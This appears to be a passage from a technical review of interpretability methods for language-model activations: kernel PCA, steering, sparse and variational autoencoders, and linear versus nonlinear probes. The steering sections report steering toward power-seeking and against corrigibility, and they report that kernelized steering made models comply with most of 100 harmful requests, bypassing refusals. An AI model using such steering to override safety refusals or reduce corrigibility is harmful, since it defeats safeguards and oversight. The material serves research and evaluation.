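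Earlier theory supported using the leading components. If the labels vary smoothly with the activations, the leading components contain most of the information about the labels, while random label errors spread evenly over all components. The leading components estimated from a modest sample are also close to those that unlimited data would give.

Montavon and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and on 10,000 greyscale photographs of ten kinds of object. The error at a given d generally fell from layer to layer, so classifiers built on later layers could be both simpler and more accurate. On the digits, an ordinary network did much of the separating in its first layers, whereas a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, did more of it in its last layers. In another test, the networks were trained only to detect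 whether an image had been flipped vertically. The early layers of the convolutional network still became better at distinguishing the digits and objects, while those of the ordinary network did not.

This method measures a layer without identifying any features in it. Rotating the d components does not change the linear classifier's predictions, so e(d) depends only on the subspace they span. Each component has 10,000 weights, one per image, and nobody tried to trace or describe them. As with any probe, a low error does not show that later layers use the label, and the analysis included no causal test of whether they do. A layer that encodes the label in a direction with little variance could also get a poor score.

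The analysis remained in use for several years. *Learning Feature Hierarchies with Centered Deep Boltzmann Machines* (2012) used it to compare layers in another type of network, *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine* (2013) extended it to brains, and *Layer-wise training of deep networks using kernel similarity* (2017) used it to evaluate a training method. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) had a similar aim but did not use a kernel, and linear probes have since become more common.

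### The claim that attention performs kernel PCA

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers let each token (a word or word fragment) collect information from other tokens. An attention layer multiplies each token's activation by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values,

oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√D) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√D),

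where D is the number of entries in a key.

This resembles the encoder of kernel PCA, which compares a new point with every training point and adds up the results with weights α. Teo and Nguyen (2024), in *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, turned the resemblance into an exact correspondence. The function exp(q·k/√D) is a kernel, the keys act as the training points, and the query is the new point. With suitable scaling, entry d of the output is the query's projection onto component d in kernel space, provided that entry d of each value vⱼ equals

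(a_dj − ā_d) / g(kⱼ).

Here a_dj is the component's weight on key j, ā_d is the average of these weights, and g(kⱼ) is the sum of the kernel values between key j and all the keys.

The claim depends on that condition, since with other values the formula is just a weighted average. There is also reason to doubt that trained networks meet it, because a real value is a fixed matrix times the token's own activation, whereas the predicted value depends on all the keys in the input. Teo and Nguyen did not prove that training produces the predicted values, but they offered two pieces of evidence from a small vision transformer. An estimate of the projection error fell during training, and the component weights they inferred from the learned values appeared to satisfy the eigenvector equation.

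Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, compared the learned and predicted values directly. They tested every attention head (one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel) in ten vision transformers, using 100 images for each model. None of the 114,000 comparisons matched within a small tolerance. They then paired the columns of the two value matrices as favourably as possible, and the highest cosine similarities they report for the ten models were between 0.29 and 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. Linear CKA, a similarity measure that disregards rotations, never exceeded 0.11, so the learned values do not seem to be rotated versions of the predicted ones.

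In nine language models, the best-matched cosine similarity ranged from 0.21 to 0.57. The tables include no baseline for random vectors, so the higher figures could come from a weak real relationship or from the matching procedure. Even these higher figures are far below what the theory predicts.

Sarıtaş and Yıldız also explained why the original evidence looked convincing. A projection cannot be longer than the vector it comes from, yet the attention outputs were far longer than the queries' images in kernel space, whose squared length was about 0.001. The estimated error fell mainly because the outputs became shorter during training.

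The eigenvector check was also unreliable. Teo and Nguyen reported eigenvalues from 4.65 to 648, but the reproduction found averages of roughly 0.00002 to 0.0003. When eigenvalues are this small, the two sides of the equation differ very little whether or not it holds. Adding random noise to the true eigenvectors produced much the same plot. Sarıtaş and Yıldız had to standardise the keys to keep some calculations stable, but this changed certain eigenvalues by at most fivefold, far too little to explain the gap.

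There is no good evidence that trained attention layers compute principal components, although the formulas for attention and kernel PCA are similar and Sarıtaş and Yıldız do not rule out other ways to interpret attention as a projection. Even if the layers did compute them, this would not help much with interpretation, because the components would come from the keys of the current input. Every new text would have its own set, so there would be no fixed component to describe or to look for in another training run.

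### Steering with kernel PCA

Researchers usually steer a language model by subtracting its average activation on examples without some behaviour from its average on examples with it, then adding a multiple of the difference to every activation. This moves each activation in a straight line, so if the activations lie on a curved manifold, a long step can leave it. A straight step in kernel space can correspond to a curved path through the activations, which might avoid this problem. But the next layer takes an ordinary activation as input, and usually no activation maps exactly to the new point in kernel space, so the method has to find an approximate pre-image before the network can continue.

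Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, do this with kernel PCA. They fit 20 components to as many as 2,000 activations, using a polynomial kernel of degree two or three. In the space of these codes, u is the direction from the average code without the behaviour to the average code with it. For each new token, the method replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + dec(enc(h) + αu) − dec(enc(h)),

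where enc is kernel PCA, dec finds an approximate pre-image, and α is the steering strength. Because only the difference between two reconstructions is added, anything the 20 components miss stays in h.

The formula also shows that a nonlinear encoder must be paired with a nonlinear decoder. With a linear decoder, such as N'konzi and Klus's closed-form one, the difference between the reconstructions would be the same vector for every h, so the method would reduce to linear steering. Raval and colleagues avoid this by fitting a nonlinear regression from codes to activations, much like the learned pre-images of Bakır and colleagues.

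They first tested the idea on artificial data from two patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. On nearly flat spheres, linear and curved steering did about equally well. On strongly curved spheres, linear steering pushed points much further off the surface than curved steering did.

Their evidence that real activations are curved is weaker. They trained VAEs on activations from a language model and divided the length of the shortest path between two points on the decoded surface by the straight-line distance between their latents. The ratio was often well above 1, which they interpret as curvature. But they measured the path in activation space and the straight-line distance in latent space, so a flat decoder that stretched all distances fivefold would give a ratio of 5.

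For the main test, they steered two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. They measured four behaviours with multiple-choice questions, and the table gives the largest increase in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour, in percentage points. The other four are tones of writing. A language model scored these out of 100, and the table gives the increase in score.

| Behaviour or tone | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
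|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Raval and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but Curveball did better than linear steering in ten of the 16 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. On Llama, linear steering was better in half the cases and much better for rudeness. On Phi, linear steering barely affected the multiple-choice answers, which could mean the chosen layer did not suit it. The experiments also do not show how steering affected the models' other abilities, so the stronger effects may have come with more damage to those abilities.

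Curveball adapts to the activation, as intended. For three of the multiple-choice behaviours on Llama, it took larger steps when an activation was further from its paired target, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.54. These were also the three behaviours where it clearly beat linear steering. The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility and close to zero for the tones.

None of this tests compression. Raval and colleagues chose the kernel settings by reconstruction error and found that kernels of degree two and three did about equally well, but they don't report how much either improved on ordinary PCA with 20 components.

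### Steering without a pre-image

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, avoid the pre-image problem by never leaving activation space. Let a₁, a₂, … be the source activations and b₁, b₂, … the target activations. The method, KAS for short, gives each activation x the score

Π(x) = average of k(x, bⱼ) − average of k(x, aᵢ),

which is the inner product of Φ(x) with the difference between the two averages in kernel space. It then moves x a fixed distance in the direction that increases the score fastest, usually in a single step. With the linear kernel this direction is always the difference between the two averages, so the method is the same as linear steering. With a Gaussian kernel, each target activation pulls x towards itself and each source activation pushes it away, and activations close to x generally have more influence than distant ones.

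To see how this can help, suppose the source activations are at 0 on a line, and the target activations are half at −2 and half at 2. Both averages are 0, so linear steering has no direction to use. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the slope of the score is about 0.63 at x = 0.5 and −0.63 at x = −0.5, so each of these points moves towards the nearer target cluster.

KAS is a kernel method but not kernel PCA, because it does not compute components or compress anything. Its results therefore provide little evidence about compression, but they show whether steering benefits from nonlinearity.

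The broadest test used multiple-choice questions on six behaviours, with a system prompt that discouraged the behaviour being tested. Abdullaev and colleagues tuned each method on 50 questions per behaviour, tested it on another 50, and also measured performance on five general benchmarks. The table compares linear steering, KAS and CHaRS, an earlier method that sorts the source and target activations into clusters.

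| Average score (%) | Unsteered | Linear | CHaRS | KAS, Gaussian kernel | KAS, kernel chosen by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, target behaviour | 21.8 | 80.5 | 84.4 | 82.5 | 83.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general ability | 71.7 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 56.5 |
| Mistral-7B, target behaviour | 31.7 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 70.5 | 81.3 |
| Mistral-7B, general ability | 69.7 | 58.8 | 58.2 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

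On Gemma, nonlinear steering helped only slightly, and all the methods reduced general ability by 12 to 15 points. On Mistral, KAS was clearly better than linear steering on both measures, but most of its gain in behaviour depended on the choice of kernel. A Gaussian kernel applied to activations rescaled to length one scored 81.1 by itself, about ten points more than the standard Gaussian. That kernel changes an activation's direction while roughly preserving its length, which may matter more here than following a curve.

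A second test measured how often steering made models comply with 100 harmful requests. KAS succeeded on 96 requests with Qwen2.5-7B and 86 with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 91 and 76 for linear steering. Both methods succeeded on 94 with Llama-3.1-8B. With so few requests, only the difference on Gemma is sizeable. In an image generator, KAS also produced a chosen visual style more strongly than an existing method at most steering strengths.

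Curveball succeeded on at most 2% of the harmful requests, but the comparison was unfavourable to it. Curveball had only 256 activations to learn from, far fewer than in its original tests. The rules also excluded settings that noticeably worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text, and on Gemma and Qwen, Curveball worked well only with those settings.

An approximate version of KAS, which replaces the kernel with one based on 64 reference activations, also did much worse on this task. Its success rate was 22% on Qwen, 55% on Gemma and 3% on Llama. Like Curveball, it uses only a few dimensions of kernel space, which may leave out information necessary for steering. This explanation is uncertain because each version used its own layer and steering strength, and because the approximation improved two behaviours and worsened two others on the multiple-choice questions.

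Abdullaev and colleagues found that KAS kept the models' text predictions closer to normal than linear steering did, even when they used just one harmful and one harmless prompt. Two points cannot reveal the shape of a manifold, so this advantage must come from something else, possibly the size of the steps.

### Better control and better understanding

These methods pass a causal test, because their steps change the model's behaviour in the intended direction. But the researchers chose the behaviour in advance and labelled the examples, so the experiments did not discover any features. In Curveball, the step combines all 20 components. Nobody moved along each component separately, described what it represents, or checked whether it recurs in other data. KAS has no components to examine, though one could trace a step to the reference prompts that influenced it most. That would explain the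 step through examples but would not identify a feature.

Better control is also only weak evidence that the underlying features are curved. Raval and colleagues sorted the activations for corrigibility into clusters and found that each cluster needed a different linear direction. Several linear features contributing to the behaviour in different contexts could produce this result without a smooth curve. CHaRS, which uses clusters, did slightly better than KAS on Gemma but much worse on Mistral.

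Curved steering is more informative when positions along the curve have known meanings. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curve to activations for concepts such as weekdays, using ordinary PCA instead of a kernel. It then searches for a path through the activations that would make the model's output change naturally from one day to another. This path followed the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.23 for a straight path.

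## Do variational encoders give better codes for activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) sets unused latents to zero, and which latents are zero can differ for each input. In a VAE, an unused latent contains random noise, so the decoder has to learn to ignore it, and a decoder that ignores a latent for one input will usually ignore it for every input. This is a poor fit for activations, because a text about dogs and a text about tax law should use mostly different features. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) calls the VAE's behaviour fixed sparsity and the SAE's adaptive sparsity, and proposes a small change that makes a VAE's sparsity adaptive.

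### Why a plain VAE uses the same latents for every input

Take a VAE with a linear decoder, in which latent j adds a fixed direction dⱼ to the reconstruction. The latent's noise then adds σⱼ²‖dⱼ‖² to the average squared error, while the VAE's penalty charges for making σⱼ small. The best compromise is

σⱼ² = β / (β + ‖dⱼ‖²),

where β is the weight of the penalty. The input does not appear in this formula. If dⱼ is long, the latent is precise on every input, including those that do not need it. If σⱼ is close to 1, dⱼ must be close to zero, so the latent is useless on every input.

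VAEs are most likely to drop rare features. If one input in 100 contains a feature, with a mean squared strength of 1 on those inputs, the feature's variance over all inputs is at most 0.01. A linear VAE uses a latent only if the variance along its direction exceeds β, and with a linear decoder the best encoder is linear too. With β = 0.02, the VAE would drop this feature, however much it matters on the inputs that contain it.

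Lu and colleagues tested this on 500,000 points, each from one of three flat 4-dimensional subspaces in a 40-dimensional space. An ideal code uses 4 latents per point, with a different set for each subspace. The VAE had 20 latents and used the same 13 on all three subspaces, roughly the 12 needed to cover all three at once.

A nonlinear decoder could in principle avoid the problem, because a few latents could stay active on every input and indicate which others the decoder should use. But a decoder flexible enough for this can also overfit, since a VAE with enough capacity can reconstruct a finite training set from a single latent, whatever the shape of the data. Another idea is to keep the linear decoder and first apply a nonlinear function that picks directions for each input. This fails because the VAE's penalty applies to the latents, not to the function's output, so nothing pushes the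 choice of directions to be sparse.

### VAEase

Lu and colleagues' method, VAEase, multiplies each latent by one minus its noise level before the decoder receives it:

z̃ⱼ = (1 − σⱼ)zⱼ.

An unused latent has σⱼ ≈ 1, so the decoder receives roughly zero, as it would in an SAE. A latent with σⱼ ≈ 0 passes through almost unchanged. With a linear decoder, the noise now adds σⱼ²(1 − σⱼ)²‖dⱼ‖² to the error, which is zero when σⱼ is 0 or 1. The encoder can therefore switch a latent on for one input and off for the next, so noise in the rare feature's latent adds no error on the 99 inputs that lack the feature. The change needs no new parameters, because a VAE's encoder already computes σⱼ. Passing the noise levels to the decoder as extra inputs would not work, because the encoder could store information in them and avoid the noise.

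Lu and colleagues consider data that lie on several manifolds of dimensions r₁, …, rₙ, and a VAEase model with at least r₁ + … + rₙ latents. They prove that, under certain conditions, as the decoder's noise variance shrinks to zero, the reconstruction error of the best solutions vanishes and these solutions use exactly rᵢ latents at almost every point of manifold i. A plain VAE cannot always do this, even for data as simple as a line with one point on it that occurs unusually often.

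Like the theorem of Zheng and colleagues for a single manifold, this one excludes circles and describes solutions that training may not reach. It also assumes that the encoder and decoder never change too abruptly. For activations, the number of latents it requires is a more serious limitation. If features are sparse linear directions, every combination of features fills its own flat region. With 100 features, two active at a time, there are 4,950 of these two-dimensional regions, so the theorem requires 9,900 latents where an SAE needs 100 atoms. The theorem fixes how many latents are active on each manifold but not what they represent, so they could still be mixtures of the real factors, as in an ordinary VAE.

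In experiments with known manifolds, VAEase came much closer to the true dimensions than the alternatives. The table shows how many latents each method used on each manifold. All methods reconstructed the data almost perfectly, using linear decoders for the flat subspaces and nonlinear decoders for the curved manifolds.

| Method | Three flat subspaces (true dimensions 4, 4, 4) | Four curved manifolds (true dimensions 5, 5, 10, 10) |
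|---|---|---|
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| SAE, standard penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |
| SAE, logarithmic penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 15, 28, 39, 31 |
| TopK SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |

These figures count all the latents used across a manifold, which can exceed the number active at any one point. The TopK SAE had exactly 4 active latents per point on the flat subspaces, so its score of 10 means different points in the same subspace activated different latents. VAEase does better than the TopK SAE here because it uses latents more consistently within each manifold, not because it uses fewer per point.

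VAEase may also be easier to train. With a single data point and fixed, perpendicular decoder directions, its loss has one minimum (apart from changes of sign), whereas an SAE's loss can have 2ᵈ minima in d dimensions. This case is too simple to show how much the difference matters in real training.

### The test on language-model activations

Lu and colleagues then trained the same five methods on 2,098,176 activations, each with 512 entries, from an intermediate layer of a Pythia language model. They ran a similar test on embeddings of 200,000 Yelp reviews. In both tests, every method had a linear decoder, which cannot follow curves, so any advantage had to come from the encoder or the training.

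| Method | Activations: error | Activations: mean active latents | Embeddings: error | Embeddings: mean active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 | 0.277 | 90.0 |
| SAE, standard penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 | 0.224 | 61.9 |
| SAE, logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 | 0.230 | 56.0 |
| TopK SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 | 0.217 | 30.0 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 | 0.187 | 16.7 |

On the activations, VAEase had 12% lower error than the TopK SAE and used 25% fewer active latents. The plain VAE was the worst on both measures, as expected from the argument about fixed sparsity.

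The count of active latents depends on a cut-off, so latents below it might still help VAEase's reconstruction. Lu and colleagues checked this on small images of clothing by removing latents one after another. The reconstruction error stayed flat until they reached the latents they had counted as active. They report similar results for their other datasets but don't show them.

It is less clear why VAEase beat the TopK SAE. Lu and colleagues suggest that TopK does worse because it always uses 30 latents, which is too many for simple inputs and too few for complex ones. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) tested this idea without a variational encoder. A small network predicts how many latents each input needs, and a penalty keeps the average within a set limit. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, their method explained 84.6% of the variance with an average of about 37 active latents,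 and a TopK SAE explained 85.7% with 40. The two were also about equal on image embeddings. So varying the number of latents does not by itself improve reconstruction much, and VAEase's larger gain probably has another cause.

The size of the dictionary may be one reason. Lu and colleagues gave every method 300 latents for 512-dimensional activations and 512 latents for 768-dimensional embeddings. Both dictionaries had fewer latents than the data had dimensions, so the TopK SAE lacked the large dictionary that normally keeps its descriptions short. They also tested only one value of k, so their results don't show how the methods compare at other levels of sparsity.

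A single direction can also dominate an error measured on whole activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 93–94% of the variance in two layers of Pythia-1.4B. In the vision model DINOv2, where the first component accounted for 96%, SAEs failed to reconstruct 1.3% of the total variance but 34% of the variance outside that component. Lu and colleagues do not break down their errors in this way or measure how the reconstructions affect the language model's predictions.

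### Adding noise to a TopK autoencoder

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, combined the two methods differently and got much worse results. They added a VAE's noise and penalty to the latents of a TopK SAE, hoping that the noise would push features apart and organise them better. They explain why this did not work in their revised version of November 2026.

In its simplest form, their model gives every latent a fixed variance of 1 and draws no samples. The terms in σⱼ cancel, leaving a penalty of ½Σμⱼ², so the method is a TopK SAE with a penalty on the squared size of its latents. To confirm this, Baker and Li built such an SAE separately. Once they had matched details such as the starting weights, they found no significant difference between the two over 13 random seeds. The squared penalty also doesn't encourage compact codes. The sum of squares is c²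 if one latent carries a contribution of size c, but only c²/2 if two latents with the same direction split it equally.

When Baker and Li turned sampling on, the share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.351 without a penalty, and to 0.329 or less with a penalty of any strength, so the noise caused most of the drop.

The noise enters before the TopK step, which keeps the 256 largest of 2,048 latents. In an SAE trained without noise, the 256th and 257th largest latents are usually almost equal, and even the weakest noise in the experiments was 80 to 540 times larger than the gap between them. Noise can also push latents that should be off into the top 256. At a noise level of 0.22, about 23 of every 1,000 latents with a mean of zero will exceed 0.44 by chance, and they can displace a latent with a mean of 0.4.

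Baker and Li examined one model that they had trained with about this much noise. Of the latents it selected, only 29% were among the 256 with the largest means, and 24% had a mean of exactly zero. When they passed the same token through twice, the decoder received largely different codes. The two selections had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.109, which corresponds to about 50 shared latents out of 256, while two random selections would share 32.

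Reducing the noise from 0.61 to 0.05 raised the explained variance from 0.25 to 0.75, and the selections became more stable. BatchTopK, which chooses the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, behaved similarly.

Results for a third type of SAE, JumpReLU, suggest that unstable selection is only part of the problem. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent instead of fixing how many are active. Strong noise reduced the number of active latents to 122, against a target of 256. With the weakest noise, the number stayed near the target, and the overlap between the latents selected in two passes was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for TopK. Yet JumpReLU lost almost as much explained variance relative to its noise-free version (0.14) as TopK did (0.15), so noise in the values of the selected latents probably does harm too.

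These results all come from one small language model, at one layer, with one dictionary size and one sparsity level. The sparsity level is also unusual, since 256 of 2,048 latents (12.5%) are active, a far larger share than in the Qwen3 SAEs described earlier.

### Why both results can hold

The two methods treat noise in unused latents differently. In VAEase, the encoder computes σⱼ deterministically from the input, and the gate uses it to remove the noise from unused latents. In Baker and Li's model, the unused latents keep their noise and can displace useful ones from the top 256. We therefore can't conclude from VAEase's success that noise helps sparse codes in general, or from Baker and Li's failure that variational methods in general don't work.

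Baker and Li suggest deciding whether to use a latent separately from calculating its value, which is close to what VAEase does. They also suggest a prior that gives exact zeros a substantial probability. *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders* (2026) shows why the choice of prior matters. It tested a VAE whose normally distributed latents pass through a ReLU, and about half of them were zero at every penalty weight of 1 or more. This would be expected if most latents stayed close to the prior, because a standard normal variable is negative half the time. With Poisson latents, which take whole-number values including zero, a stronger penalty did produce more zeros. At equal sparsity, the two kinds of latent reconstructed the data about equally well.

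### What a sparser code says about interpretability

Lu and colleagues assume that fewer active latents are easier to explain, but they did not examine what any latent represents. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the assumption some support. It compared SAEs on three language models and found that automated interpretability scores were highest for codes with few active latents. A sparser code may therefore be easier to describe.

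A code can also be too sparse to contain the right features. Suppose that half of all inputs contain only feature A, the other half contain both A and B, and the two features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. If only one latent may be active, an SAE with the correct atoms, A and B, has an average squared error of ½. An SAE with atoms for A and "A + B" has no error, even though one of its atoms is a mixture.

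Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect on artificial data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed only 5 active latents, a trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct features. The trained SAE did better by mixing features that tend to occur together, and this affected all of its latents. Features that rarely occur together also leaked into each other with a negative sign. In their example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". They prove that when the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. They also estimate that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

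VAEase may therefore get lower error with fewer latents because it finds better features, or because its latents mix more features together. Nobody knows the true number of active features in Pythia, so we cannot tell which from the number of latents.

An SAE can have the correct number of active latents and still learn the wrong features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others, and gave each SAE the right number of latents and the right sparsity. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%.

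Tests of the latents themselves are more informative than reconstruction error, but their results are not always consistent. Stępień and colleagues measured how often narrow latents absorb part of a broad one. With a budget of 80 active latents, their adaptive method had an absorption rate of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for TopK, but with a budget of 20 it did slightly worse than TopK. Letting the number of active latents vary may therefore make them somewhat more interpretable even when it does not improve reconstruction.

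Baker and Li compared one of their fixed-variance models with a TopK SAE cut down to the same number of working latents. On a test of removing an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession, the fixed-variance model scored 0.10 and the TopK SAE 0.02. On a test of whether removing latents for one concept leaves others intact, the scores were 0.11 and 0.19, so neither model did better on both tests.

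## Do nonlinear probes find structure or create it?

Researchers choose in advance which property a probe should predict, so they don't have to work out what a latent means. But a probe's success is hard to interpret. A flexible probe may succeed because the network represents the property, or because the probe itself computes the property from other information in the activation.

### Linear, kernel and neural probes

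A linear probe gives an activation h the score w·h + b and predicts that the property is present if the score is positive. The boundary between "present" and "absent" is therefore flat, however w is chosen. The difference-of-means probe uses w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the property. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance matrix within the two groups. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary for reasons unrelated to the property. Logistic regression fits w directly to predict the labels.

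A kernel probe compares h with labelled training activations h₁, …, hₙ and computes

α₁k(h₁, h) + … + αₙk(hₙ, h) + b.

A kernel probe has the same form as a kernel PCA component, but its weights are trained to separate the labels rather than to capture variance. A neural probe passes h through one or more hidden layers with a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Both can learn nonlinear boundaries between labels.

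### Four points that no line can separate

Suppose a network stores the truth of two statements about a text as numbers h₁ and h₂, each 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. A researcher wants to know whether the network represents the product h₁h₂, which is 1 when the two numbers are equal and −1 when they differ. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) then have label 1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label −1.

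To classify the first two points correctly, a linear probe would need w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives b > 0. Likewise, the other two points require b < 0, so no line classifies all four correctly. The rule "h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1" misclassifies only (−1, −1), so the best possible accuracy is 75%.

A probe that receives the product as a third input classifies all four points from its sign. A kernel probe with k(x, y) = (x·y)² can produce the product itself. With weights of 1 on the first two points and −1 on the others, its score is

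2(h₁ + h₂)² − 2(h₁ − h₂)² = 8h₁h₂.

A neural probe needs only two ReLU units, because |h₁ + h₂| − 1 equals the product at all four points.

These probes would succeed on any network that stores h₁ and h₂, even if its later layers never compare the two facts. If the network had already computed the product and stored it along a third direction, a linear probe would have found it. A nonlinear probe could therefore outperform a linear one for at least three reasons: the network stores the product in a nonlinear form, a later layer computes it, or only the probe computes it.

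The nonlinear probe would also have succeeded with meaningless labels. Given h₁, h₂, their product and a constant, it can fit all 16 ways of labelling the four points. A linear probe in d dimensions can also fit any labelling of d + 1 points, provided the points do not all lie in a lower-dimensional flat space. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries could thus fit random labels on 4,097 examples.

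### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a standard check for this in 2019, called a control task. The researcher gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "walked" might always belong to class 3. A second probe of the same design then learns to predict these labels. The network cannot represent labels that the researcher made up afterwards, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

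Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a linear probe that scores 90% on the property and 45% on the control has a selectivity of 45 points. A neural probe that scores 92% and 55% is more accurate on the property, but its selectivity is 37 points.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran this check on 25 language models and six languages. At every layer, they trained a linear probe and a neural probe with 64 hidden units to predict a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The neural probe predicted base forms slightly more accurately at most depths, but its selectivity was consistently lower. Its selectivity was also lower on average for inflection, though about equal to the linear probe's in some models. Li and Subramani conclude that some of the neural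 probe's extra accuracy comes from memorisation.

Selectivity was about 40 to 60 points for inflection but close to zero for base forms, even in early layers where probes predicted the base form with 80% to 100% accuracy. The low figure is hard to interpret because a word's spelling nearly always determines its base form, just as it determines the random label in the control task. A probe that recognises words could therefore do well on both tasks, even if the network represented base forms perfectly. With inflection, thousands of words share a few categories, so a probe that reads the category has a large advantage over one that memorises words.

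Selectivity also cannot detect a probe that computes the property itself. If 1,000 words are spread evenly over the four points and each word gets a random label of 1 or −1, a probe gets barely more than half of these labels right, because it gives the same answer to all words at the same point. It scores 100% on the product, so its selectivity is almost 50 points, even if the network never compares the two facts.

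Limiting the number of parameters does not solve this problem either. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, White and colleagues found in 2021 that kernel probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than linear probes with the same number of parameters. Matching the parameter counts makes it less likely that the gain came from extra capacity to memorise, but a probe can still multiply h₁ by h₂ with only one parameter.

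### Probes that detect wrong answers

Two studies from 2026 compare linear and nonlinear probes on a more practical task, detecting a language model's wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer about 10,000 medical questions ten times each and trained probes on the activation at the end of an answer. Liu measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 by chance. A linear probe reached 0.720 and a Gaussian-kernel classifier 0.734. On a different task, classifying the model's failures, a neural probe did no better than a linear one.

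The kernel's gain is small compared with the effect of changing the data. Liu's linear probe for correctness scored 0.716 on answers held out from training but 0.610 on an independent test set. Liu attributes most of this drop to a difference in temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are.

Liu also tried to use what the probes had found to correct the model. The model sometimes failed on questions it usually got right. A linear probe separated these failures from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. But none of 29 variants of linear steering, tested on 1,273 questions, made the model noticeably more accurate, and the probe's confidence about a question did not predict how steering would affect it (correlation −0.002). Even a linear probe can thus find information that doesn't help correct the model. A probe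 for correctness was still useful for deciding when to withhold an answer, which requires only prediction.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026), a neural probe with three hidden layers did better than logistic regression, LDA and difference of means. Because a probe might learn shortcuts such as the length of an answer, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probes to predict whether the added word was right. All four combinations of correct or wrong answer and "True" or "False" were equally common in training, so neither the answer nor the added word predicted the label by itself.

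They trained the probes on questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, then tested them on new TriviaQA questions and, without retraining, on two other datasets. The table shows the AUROC of the neural probe and of LDA, the best linear probe on the TriviaQA validation data for all three models.

| Model | TriviaQA, neural | TriviaQA, LDA | HaluEval, neural | HaluEval, LDA | PopQA, neural | PopQA, LDA |
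|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The neural probe's average advantage over LDA was about 0.075 on TriviaQA and 0.04 on the unseen datasets, so roughly half of it remained on new data. The neural probe beat all three linear probes in five of the six tests on unseen data. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where difference of means scored 0.67, although it had been the weakest probe on the TriviaQA validation data. PopQA asks about obscure people and things, and the models often asked for clarification instead of answering. The scoring counted these requests as errors, so the PopQA labels are less reliable.

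The neural probe's results changed more when Bhandari and colleagues tested the probes on TriviaQA answers without the added word. It still led on Gemma, with 0.70 against 0.64 for the best linear probe. On Llama it was no better than chance, while two linear probes scored about 0.56. No probe worked on Qwen.

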